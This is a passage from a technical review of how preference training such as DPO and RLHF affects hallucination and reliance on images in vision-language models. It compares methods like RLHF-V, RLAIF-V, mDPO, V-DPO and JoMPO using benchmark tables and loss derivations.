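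Asadi and colleagues attribute the behaviour to joint training on images and text. A model that can often predict the answer from the question alone may learn to do that instead of using the image. They acknowledge that this is an inference and that they did not test it with controlled training runs or by examining the models' internal activations.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that the training loss never covers absent or unrelated images. If every question in the training data comes with its proper image, no example penalizes a model for answering without one. The study trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. They gave mirages in 45% to 88% of such cases before this training and in 3% to 18% afterwards. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining ones came from wrong images of the right general kind, which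 are much harder to recognize as wrong. The models also began to decline some questions whose images were valid.

The study trained only small sets of weights added to the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. The large improvement is therefore good evidence that the fault lay in how the language model had learned to respond. It is weaker evidence about how the fault arose, because new training can suppress a behavior whatever its cause.

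If the proposal is correct, ordinary training on images and questions is enough to produce mirages, and preference optimization could then strengthen or weaken an existing tendency. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the newest versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones, and suggested that continued training can make the problem worse. But successive versions differ in much more than their preference training.

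## When has preference training reduced ungrounded claims?

The best evidence that preference training helps comes from testing finished open models before and after adding a preference stage. In most of these comparisons, the model invented far fewer details after the added stage, although some of the gain came from leaving more out.

### From crowdworkers to automatic judges

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained with RLHF, using crowdworkers' choices between the two whole answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In early runs, their reward model sometimes missed invented details because it had started from a vision-language model with the same weaknesses as the model being trained. They therefore gave the reward model five human-written captions of the image or, for some questions, written explanations of the correct answer to check answers against. They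 also deducted reward for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

The fairest baseline is Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model just before reinforcement learning, which scored 1.8 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench. Ordinary RLHF left that score at 1.8, even though the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, rose from 86.3 to 93.4. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to earn higher rewards with longer answers rather than more accurate ones. With the captions and penalties added, the MMHal-Bench score rose modestly to 2.1, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The paper's headline 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench compares LLaVA-RLHF with other models, not with its own earlier version.

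Ranking whole answers is also imprecise, since one answer may get the clock right and the chairs wrong while the other does the reverse. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead had annotators rewrite the false parts of about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. A typical answer had 64 words and two or three false segments, most often about objects, positions or numbers. The corrected answer was treated as preferred and the original as rejected, so the two differed only where the original was wrong. The team then trained Muffin on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words five times the weight of the rest.

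On Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions of photographs, the share of descriptions with at least one absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. People also checked 146 answers for errors of every kind. RLHF-V's recipe includes some ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of human-answered questions about images, and the team tested that step separately:

| Answers with an error, % | Muffin | Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | Full RLHF-V |
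|---|---|---|---|
| About objects | 33.6 | 34.3 | 21.9 |
| About positions | 16.4 | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| About numbers | 26.0 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| Of any kind | 74.7 | 65.1 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement therefore came from fine-tuning without any preferences. But fine-tuning did not reduce errors about objects and positions, so the whole gain there came from the corrections. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in object errors, while the fall in errors of any kind is 26%. Plain DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, three answers worse than the weighted version, so the corrections probably mattered more than the weighting. Training on 200 corrections worked about as well as training on roughly ten times as many comparisons from Sun and colleagues.

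Many of the same researchers then replaced the annotators with an open model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question several times with the same settings. A language model split every answer into claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A larger model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, answered these questions from the image. An answer lost a point each time the larger model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes", and the answer that lost fewer points was preferred. The team ran four rounds of DPO, each with 4,000 instructions and fresh answers from the latest version of the model.

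The share of Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. In the human check, the share of answers with any error fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Splitting answers into claims was essential. When the judge scored whole answers instead, people agreed with 67% of its rankings, down from 97% with separate claims. Training on the whole-answer rankings left 53% of descriptions mentioning an absent object, against 21% in a matching run that used separate claims.

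Preference training reduced errors even without a stronger judge. OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, was trained on its own verdicts on its own claims, and the share of its answers with an error fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. When asked directly, the model could evidently identify as false some of the claims it had made in its descriptions, so at least some of its errors were not failures of perception.

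### Why a model learns more from its own answers

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues replaced the model's own preferred answers with human-corrected ones. Although the corrected answers were more accurate, 25.7% of descriptions were faulty after training with them, compared with 10.1% when the preferred answers came from the model.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that how well preference training works depends on whether the answers are on-policy. On-policy answers are usually those sampled from the model being trained, but the paper also counts any answer the reference model is reasonably likely to give. Human corrections and GPT-4V's rewrites often don't meet even this looser definition.

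DPO penalizes moving away from the reference model, which limits how far a reward can raise an answer's probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and a correct answer gets one point more reward than every alternative. Training then multiplies its probability by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, before rescaling. If the reference model gave that answer 2% of the time, the trained model will give it almost always, but if the reference model gave it one time in a billion, the trained model will give it only about twice in 100,000 tries, and users will keep seeing the old mistake.

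The training loss doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on ratios. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million lowers the loss exactly as much as raising it from 0.01% to 10%. As the ratio grows, the training updates shrink, even if the preferred answer is still very unlikely. Answers that start with near-zero probability are therefore hard to learn, though Yang and colleagues overstate this when they say a model can never learn them, since a language model gives every possible answer some probability. They tracked 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected, and plain DPO hardly changed the probability of the corrected versions.

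GPT-4V corrected 4,800 of LLaVA-1.5's answers with as few changes as possible. To make these corrections likely before DPO, the team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them and on reference answers. The team then ran DPO with the fine-tuned model as the new reference model. The table gives the share of faulty descriptions and the coverage on AMBER.

| | 7B: faulty, % | 7B: coverage, % | 13B: faulty, % | 13B: coverage, % |
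|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 54.1 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 12.8 | 48.3 |

Combining fine-tuning with DPO worked best, but it also involved an extra round of training. If fine-tuning makes DPO more effective, the combined reduction should be larger than the sum of the reductions from each method alone. It was larger in the 13B model (19.0 points against 14.7) but not in the 7B model (23.1 against 23.6), so in the smaller model fine-tuning may just have added a benefit of its own.

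Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They took a LLaVA-1.5-7B model that had already had one round of preference training and trained it again with DPO in two versions. In one, both answers in each pair came from the model. In the other, they replaced the preferred answer with the dataset's reference answer and kept everything else the same. With the model's own answers, the share of faulty descriptions on Object HalBench fell from 48.7% to 13.7%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 50% to 34%. With the reference answers, the rates fell only to 24.3% and 48%.

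This shows that the source of the preferred answers matters, but there are two possible explanations. Yang and colleagues argue that the model gives reference answers too low a probability to learn them. Reference answers also differ in style from the model's own, so the model can lower the loss by learning the style instead of learning to check the image. The RLAIF-V team favours this explanation, and sampled both the preferred and rejected answers from the same model partly to avoid the problem. Both effects may well occur, and using the model's own answers reduces both.

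### Detectors, classifiers and deliberate errors

In CHAIR-DPO, a method from Compagnoni and colleagues, an object detector decides which of two answers from the model is better. They discarded every pair in which both answers had the same share of objects missing from the image, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, the share of that model's descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 50.6% to 14.4% with β set to 0.2. For the newer LLaVA-MORE-8B, it fell from 51.2% to 11.8%.

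Those COCO figures overstate the method's benefit, since the training signal and the test both use CHAIR with the same 80 object categories. The fall on AMBER, which has its own images and annotations, is better evidence that the model learned something general. After training, LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as before on most broader benchmarks, but LLaVA-MORE's accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, dropped from 39.4% to 36.8%.

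When answers are only ranked against each other, a description that invents one object ranks above one that invents two, and training then makes everything in the preferred description more likely, including the invented object. Yu, Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to judge whether an answer contains any hallucination. The classifier was trained on 8,400 answers labelled by the model DeepSeek-V3, and it receives the correct answer along with the image. For each question, Yu and colleagues sampled five answers and kept the question only if the classifier judged some of them free of hallucinations and others not. They used the cleanest answer as the preferred one and the most clearly faulty as the rejected one.

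LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 61% to 30% after two rounds of training. With questions whose answers were all clean or all faulty left in the training data, the rate was 65%, even though the model had nearly twice as much data.

Lu and colleagues' method, APASI, does not use a judge. It takes the model's own description as the preferred answer and has the model make a worse copy. The model replaces about a fifth of the sentences with new ones that it writes without the image. Each new sentence is about an object that often appears with those already in the description. For example, the model might add a refrigerator to the description of a kitchen that doesn't have one. The preferred answer may also contain errors, but almost certainly fewer than the copy.

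Preference training on pairs that contrast sentences written with the image and sentences written without it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of faulty descriptions from 51.0% to 38.1% with 23,000 images, and to 23.2% with 130,000. The smaller run used only images and prompts that the model had already seen in instruction tuning, so its improvement did not depend on new images. The contrast in these pairs trains the model fairly directly against guessing from context.

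*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) adds a visual hint to the prompt used to generate preference pairs. The model captions a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each drawing with the photograph and lists the objects they share. Objects that recur are likely to be in the photograph. The model then writes eight descriptions with this list in its prompt, and the judge picks the best and worst grounded. DPO trains the model on that pair without the list, so the model must learn to ground its descriptions without the hint.

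The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that were faulty fell from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. For the 13B version, it fell from 44.6% to 2.6% and from 28.1% to 9.2%. The results also depended on which model wrote the eight descriptions. The average of five hallucination rates was 3.7 when LLaVA wrote its own, but between 11 and 16 when GPT-5 mini or one of two larger Qwen models wrote them.

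Newer models gained much less. This is the same average before and after training:

| Model | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 11.5 | 8.7 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14% |

The newer models made fewer ungrounded claims before preference training, and their remaining errors were evidently harder to remove. Most of the large reductions in this literature come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to what the same training would do for a current model.

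### Do the models just say less?

A model can lower its hallucination rate without getting better at recognizing objects. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen contains ten objects, and a model names six of them plus two that are absent. Its CHAIRi is 2/8, or 25%, and its coverage is 60%. It has high confidence in four of the real objects, but low confidence in the other two, a kettle and a towel, and in the two absent ones, a toaster and a chair. Training then raises the confidence required to mention an object, so the model drops all four low-confidence objects. CHAIRi falls to zero and coverage to 40%, but the model's evidence about each object is unchanged. A model that had become better at recognizing objects would drop only the toaster and the chair, reaching a CHAIRi of zero with coverage still at 60%.

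Descriptions seem to get shorter after preference training. In two examples from Compagnoni and colleagues, training with CHAIR-DPO cut one description from 86 words to 52 and the other from 97 to 66. In the first, of a woman painting a wall, the trained model no longer mentioned two people and a chair that weren't in the image. It added her glasses, which the earlier description had left out, but dropped a couch that the researchers had not marked as an error.

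The scoring rule that DPO implies can favour short answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used the rule from their trained 12B model to choose the best of 64 answers by LLaVA-1.5, and the chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than average. When they divided each score by the answer's length, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer than average. For training, they dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers differed by less than a word on average, so the model could learn little from length alone.

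Coverage measures the loss more directly than length, because it counts real objects and not words. These are results on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | CHAIR, % | Faulty descriptions, % | Coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 34.7 | 51.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0 | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2.2 | 11.6 | 47.9 |
| Classifier-ranked pairs | 2.4 | 13.6 | 48.6 |
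| mDPO | 4.4 | 24.5 | 52.4 |
| MFPO | 4.1 | 22.5 | 55.7 |

(LLaVA-RLHF is missing because it started from a different model. Several papers list it under LLaVA-1.5, where it appears to raise the share of faulty descriptions to 46.6%, but that is not a before-and-after comparison.)

The four methods with the fewest faulty descriptions all lost some coverage, though RLAIF-V lost only about one point. These losses are too small for random omission to explain the gains. For every 100 annotated objects, the original model names about 52, plus roughly four that are absent from the image. After CHAIR-DPO, it names about 47, plus roughly 1.4 that are absent. Real mentions fell by a tenth and invented ones by two thirds, whereas random omission would have cut both by a tenth and left CHAIR unchanged. As in the kitchen example, the model was selective about what it left out, which requires some information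 about which claims are doubtful, but not necessarily more than it had before.

On POPE's adversarial yes-or-no questions, where answer length plays no part, RLAIF-V mainly made LLaVA-1.5-7B more cautious. Accuracy and precision figures from Yang and colleagues imply that the original model correctly said "yes" to 80% of the objects that were present and wrongly to 10% of those that were absent. After RLAIF-V, the rates were 67% and 4%. The criterion, c, moved from about +0.23 to +0.69, a large shift towards "no", while sensitivity, d', rose only from 2.12 to 2.24, which could be chance. This confirms the shift that RLAIF-V's F1 scores on AMBER and POPE had suggested.

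Yang and colleagues' own model shifted in much the same way, but during fine-tuning. The later DPO stage barely changed either rate. Fine-tuning raised coverage slightly, and DPO then lowered it by about five points. A label such as "more conservative" therefore covers at least two changes, which can arise at different stages of training.

These small models' caution also weakens the claim that they are more trustworthy than GPT-4V. Yu, Xu and colleagues' 13B model gave faulty descriptions on AMBER 12.8% of the time, compared with 30.7% for GPT-4V. But it mentioned only 47.9% of the annotated objects, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4V, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

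Coverage held up in the last two rows of the table. The mDPO and MFPO methods compare images as well as answers, and they add an "anchor", a term that discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely. MFPO raised coverage by four points while nearly halving CHAIR. A higher threshold cannot do that, because it can only remove objects from a description. These two methods are the best evidence in the table that preference training can do more than make a model cautious, although they also left errors in more descriptions than the other methods did. It is less clear what protected coverage. When Yang and colleagues removed a similar anchor from their method, coverage fell by two points in the 7B model but not in the 13B one.

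Tests of general visual understanding provide another check, because a model can't raise its score on them by saying less. After Nam and Jeong's training, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP and from 61.9% to 64.4% on CV-Bench, two benchmarks that require close attention to the image. In the same tests, RLAIF-V scored 42.4% on CV-Bench, far below the original model, even though it rarely invented objects in descriptions. A lower hallucination rate can evidently accompany either better or worse answers about an image.

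Nam and Jeong also let DPO update the image encoder and then tested the encoder without the language model. A simple classifier that learned from two examples per category recognized 36.1% of ImageNet photographs from the new encoder's output, up from 35.4%. The score on a second test, labeling the regions of a picture, rose from 34.7% to 35.9%. These gains are far too small to account for the fall in faulty descriptions from 51.3% to 4.0%, so most of that improvement must come from how the language model uses the encoder's output and which details it leaves out.

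## How can preference training teach a model to ignore the image?

Because both answers in a DPO pair come with the same image, nothing in the loss requires the model to use it. If the wording alone reveals which answer is preferred, the model can learn the preference from the text.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image:

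log π(y⁺ | v, x) − log π(y⁻ | v, x) = T + I

T = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

T is the preference that the model would have if it received only the question, and I is whatever the image adds to it. The DPO loss depends only on how far the sum has moved since training began. If ΔT and ΔI are the changes in the two parts, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β(ΔT + ΔI) )

Raising T by 2 therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as raising I by 2.

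Suppose a training set contains pairs of dog descriptions, and the preferred answer is always the more detailed one. For one photograph, y⁺ is "A brown dog is lying on a striped rug" and y⁻ is "A dog is lying down". Annotators chose the longer answer because its details were right. The model could learn to favour details that match the picture, or details of any kind. If either preference widens the gap by 2, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31 with β at 0.5.

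The two habits give different results on a photograph of a dog lying on bare grass. Suppose that before training, the wording favoured neither answer and the picture favoured "A dog is lying down" by 1.5, making it about 4.5 times as likely as the rug answer. If the model has learned to favour any details, the wording now favours the rug answer by 2. The rug answer is then ahead by 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as likely as the true one. The image still contributes 1.5, so the model's perception is no worse, but training has produced image neglect because the wording now outweighs the image.

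A textual shortcut also weakens the training signal for using the image. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−β(ΔT + ΔI)), which starts at 0.5. Once wording alone raises β(ΔT + ΔI) to 2.2, this factor has fallen to 0.1.

The shortcut can lower the loss further when it matches the preferred answer more often. If the detailed answer is preferred in 90% of pairs, favouring details can bring the average loss down to 0.33. At 60% it can reach only 0.67, and at 50% it cannot improve on the starting value of 0.69. If wording did not predict which answer was preferred, the model would have to use the image to lower the loss.

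### Training without the images

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether real preference data allows such a shortcut. They used DPO to train two copies of Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, one normally and one with every image removed. Both copies learned from 10,000 pairs from Silkie, a dataset in which GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models. The copy trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench as the other, or slightly better.

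The images evidently added nothing measurable to what this model learned from the pairs. But ordinary DPO had raised its score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 on 96 questions, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. The result also concerns only training, so a model trained this way may still use an image when it answers.

Their method, mDPO, adds a term that compares the same answer under two images:

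L_image = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | v, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v, x) ) − β log( π(y⁺ | v⁻, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v⁻, x) ) )

Here v⁻ is a degraded image, a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Because the answer is the same on both sides, its text-only probability cancels, so making detailed answers more likely regardless of the image cannot lower this loss. Training has to increase the probability of the answer about the striped rug given the full photograph, relative to its probability given the crop, beyond that ratio in the reference model.

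mDPO also includes an anchor to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely. Wang and colleagues removed each addition in turn and retrained Bunny on the same pairs. Before any preference training, 43.0% of its Object HalBench descriptions mentioned an absent object.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench descriptions with an absent object, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
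| DPO with anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO with image term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO with both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image term helped more than the anchor, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. mDPO also improved as the number of pairs grew, while plain DPO did not. Experts rated mDPO's answers on MMHal-Bench as equal to or better than DPO's in 89% of cases.

The choice of degraded image strongly affected the results. When an unrelated photograph replaced the crop, 40.7% of descriptions mentioned an absent object, almost the same as with the anchor alone. Wang and colleagues explain that random images are too easy to tell apart from the original. With larger crops, of 20% to 50%, the rate was 33.7%.

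About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of its eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image. The score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. The mDPO model may have learned to check premises against the image, or it may dispute premises more readily whether or not they are false. The benchmark has no matching questions with true premises to separate these explanations, and each category has only 12 questions. On questions about attributes such as colour, the score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO.

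### When both answers become less likely

The anchor addresses a flaw that DPO has with or without images. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even as the model becomes less likely to give either one.

In the motorcycle example, the loss would also have dropped to 0.41 if the probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.02 to 0.01 and the probability of the wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.0375. Answers outside the pair would then have gained about 0.27 in total probability.

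Wang and colleagues found that the probability of preferred answers often fell during DPO. One likely reason is that the two answers in a pair tend to share much of their wording, so making the rejected answer less likely also affects the preferred one.

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which is a particular problem for grounding. That answer is often the only one somebody has checked against the image, so the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has checked.

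The anchor is

L_anchor = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | v, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v, x) ) − δ )

with δ at zero by default. With β at 0.5, this term is 0.69 at the start, rises to 0.88 if the probability of the preferred answer halves, and drops to 0.53 if it doubles. It discourages a fall but does not rule one out, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can outweigh the penalty. Nor does it require the model to use the image, since making the preferred answer more likely under every image would satisfy it. Similar anchors on the rejected answer and the degraded image brought no clear improvement.

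### Later methods

Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, changed the training objective itself. Besides rewarding preferred answers, V-DPO rewards the model for giving different probabilities with the image than without it:

+ α · KL( π(y | v, x) ‖ π(y | x) )

The team estimated the probabilities without an image by replacing the image's representation with zeros. The resulting loss subtracts (α/β)I from the gap ΔT + ΔI, and training treats the subtracted term as a constant within each step. A pair therefore keeps influencing the model for longer if the image supports the preferred answer than if only the wording does.

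Xie and colleagues used V-DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic pairs. Some of the pairs contrast a photograph with an edited copy in which an unexpected object replaces an ordinary one. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 53% with V-DPO and 59% with DPO on the same data. On POPE, F1 was 86.9 with V-DPO and 86.4 with DPO. When the training data was instead 5,000 pairs of human corrections from RLHF-V, V-DPO's F1 gain over DPO was only 0.1.

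Xing and colleagues kept mDPO's image term in RE-ALIGN but replaced the crop with a similar photograph from the training set. They also used that photograph to produce the rejected answer. GPT-4o mini blanks out the objects, attributes and relations in a good description, and the model fills the gaps given this photograph instead of the original, which produces a fluent description with plausible errors.

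Adding the image term to DPO on these data raised the POPE score from 88.2 to 88.7 on questions about random objects, but the score on adversarial questions stayed at about 85.2. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 66.3% to 68.1%. The team tried giving the image term a quarter, half and three quarters of its full weight. All three settings have identical scores on all five tests, which is unlikely unless there was a mistake, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the term's weight matters.

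*Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) went further in removing the textual shortcut. Its method, JoMPO, uses 5,000 pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically but DINOv2 does not. In one pair, a monarch butterfly faces left in one image and right in the other. GPT-4o wrote a question and an answer for each image. Each answer is preferred with its own image and rejected with the other, so a fixed preference for either wording helps on one image and hurts equally on the other.

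JoMPO also ranks three conditions for each answer. The answer should gain most with its own image, less with no image, and least with the contradictory one. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the DPO rewards of the answer under these conditions, the ranking loss is

L_rank = −log [ e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃) · e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + e^s₃) ]

After JoMPO, 12.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions on Object HalBench mentioned an absent object, compared with 28.3% after DPO on the same training data and 26.0% after DPO with a cropped-image term. Removing the ranking raised the share of faulty descriptions on AMBER from 20.8% to 24.0%, while removing the symmetry between the two images raised it only to 21.3%. On MMHal-Bench, symmetry mattered slightly more than ranking. Balancing the wording evidently helps, but it was not the main source of the improvement on AMBER.

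In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs, and tracked its progress on the rest. They sorted the remaining pairs into four groups by how easily other models could tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. Rewards rose fastest on the easiest pairs and stayed lowest on the hardest, which they interpret as overfitting to easy examples. The study did not compare images.

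DA-DPO estimates each pair's difficulty in two ways. It uses CLIP to measure how much better the preferred answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA to measure how much more probable the preferred answer is. It combines these into a number between 1 and 2 and multiplies β by it. Easier pairs get a larger β, which makes their loss level off after a smaller change in the model, so they stop affecting training sooner.

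This study does not establish whether the easy pairs are the ones with textual shortcuts, because a pair also counts as easy if the rejected answer plainly contradicts the picture. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs brought no consistent improvement, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the loss of varied examples.

All these methods except RE-ALIGN have published results on AMBER. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object absent from the image. Within each row, plain DPO and the new method used the same data.

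| Method | Model | Preference data | Before | Plain DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | Bunny-3B | Silkie | 64.9 | 58.9 | 37.7 |
| mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Silkie | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| V-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Synthetic pairs | 36.4 | 33.6 | 30.8 |
| V-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 36.4 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| JoMPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Contrasting images | 34.7 | 26.8 | 20.8 |
| DA-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | BPO | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
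| DA-DPO | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO | 70.4 | 59.0 | 51.8 |

Plain DPO barely helped LLaVA-1.5-7B when the training data came from Silkie or BPO, but it worked as well as V-DPO with RLHF-V's corrections. The two answers in each RLHF-V pair differ only where the original was wrong, so style and length are little guide to which one is preferred. This fits the idea that the shortcut comes from the data as much as from the loss. The new methods, except JoMPO, gained most where plain DPO had done badly. JoMPO's training also began with two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, whose effect Kim and Yoon did not measure separately.

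### When plain DPO made hallucination worse

In several of these experiments, a model hallucinated more after plain DPO than before it:

| Model | Preference data | Measure | Before, % | After DPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | BPO | Faulty descriptions, AMBER | 33.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Silkie | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | 57 | 65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF | Faulty descriptions, Object HalBench | 54.7 | 58.3 |
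| Bunny-3B | Silkie | Faulty descriptions, Object HalBench | 43.0 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO | Hallucination rate, MMHal-Bench | 37 | 38 |

The last two increases are about four descriptions out of 300 and one answer out of 96, which could easily be chance. Even the rise from 57% to 65% is only about eight answers. Each of the five models also improved on at least one other hallucination measure. For example, the 13B model's share of faulty descriptions on Object HalBench fell from 56.3% to 39.0%.

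That model's result on AMBER, which covers about a thousand images, is too large to be chance, but ignoring the image is probably not the main cause. After DPO, the model mentioned 61.9% of the annotated objects, up from 52.4%, and the share of its mentions that were wrong fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%. Because it named more objects, more of its descriptions contained at least one mistake. The model seems to have learned to say more, as in the example of the dog and the rug, with about the same accuracy per object.

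DPO on BPO also damaged other abilities. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about relations and attributes in real photographs, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%. With DA-DPO it fell only to 59.8%. Some of the drop could come from a change in the form of the answers, but a model that had learned to rely more on images should not lose 17 points on such a test.

### Do image terms restore reliance on the image?

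The most direct evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who measured the gap in log probability between accurate and hallucinated answers, with and without the image. V-DPO widened the gap by 19.17 with the image and by 6.35 without it, so about a third of the change did not require the image. Plain DPO widened the text-only gap by more, 7.58. On pairs that differ only in the image, and so can't be told apart by their wording, V-DPO widened the gap by 11.01 and DPO by 9.37.

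V-DPO thus shifted learning modestly towards the image. Plain DPO also taught this model to distinguish images, probably because the training data included pairs that contrasted images. But V-DPO still strengthened the text-only preference. Any method that adds an image term to the ordinary DPO loss will probably do the same, because the ordinary part still rewards textual shortcuts.

An image term can also introduce shortcuts. If the rejected image is always cropped or masked, the model can lower the loss by making answers less likely whenever a picture looks damaged. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, make a similar objection to generated and retrieved images, which often differ from the original in style or background. They instead edit one detail of the photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Kim and Yoon's comparison suggests that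 the choice of rejected image matters less than these objections imply. Their MMHal-Bench scores ranged only from 2.35 with random images to 2.44 with carefully matched ones, and crops reached 2.42.

Deng and colleagues also found a mathematical fault in the image term. In DPO, part of the reward cancels when two answers share a prompt and an image, but it does not cancel when one answer appears with two different images. Image terms leave that part out anyway, which shifts the target by an unknown amount for each pair. They therefore lack DPO's theoretical justification, although mDPO's results show that they can still work in practice. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by putting both images in a single prompt and telling the model which one to answer about.

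Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a model relies more on the image. In Xing and colleagues' tests, mDPO changed none of LLaVA-1.5-7B's three POPE scores by more than 0.1, although it had greatly reduced invented objects in descriptions. Training also sometimes reduced coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model mentions. Bunny's coverage on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 67.4% after mDPO. When Kim and Yoon applied JoMPO to the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, faulty descriptions fell from 54.5% to 23.5%, but coverage fell from 72.1% to 62.0%. Part of the improvement in both models therefore came from more cautious descriptions that left out more of the annotated objects.

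The results on LLaVA-1.5-7B support JoMPO more strongly. Coverage rose from 51.6% to 58.9% while faulty descriptions decreased, and the model gained 3.0 points on MMVP and 1.4 on CV-Bench, where saying less does not help. But plain DPO on the same images raised coverage just as much, to 59.0%, and Kim and Yoon did not report DPO's scores on MMVP or CV-Bench. The gains may come as much from the carefully matched data as from the image terms.

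Feng and colleagues instead compared the model's internal activations at the last token for 200 images and for copies that lacked the key part of the picture. In LLaVA, the two sets of activations largely overlapped both before and after DPO. This suggests that DPO did not make the model more sensitive to the missing evidence. It does not show that DPO made the model less sensitive, because the overlap existed before DPO, and activations that overlap in a plot may still differ in ways that affect the answer.

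Preference training can also change how a model weighs images against text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 questions, each with a picture of a passage altered to support a wrong answer. Afterwards the model followed misleading images less often. But when an image was followed by text that contradicted it, the model favored the text even more than before. Every image in the training pairs was misleading, so the model could have lowered the loss either by checking what the images said or by distrusting images in general.

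Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kim and Yoon report tests with edited or missing photographs before and after training. Such tests would be especially useful for JoMPO, because its ranking loss makes an answer less likely when its image is missing than when it is present, but includes no examples of saying that the image is missing.

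## Where does the habit of answering without evidence come from?

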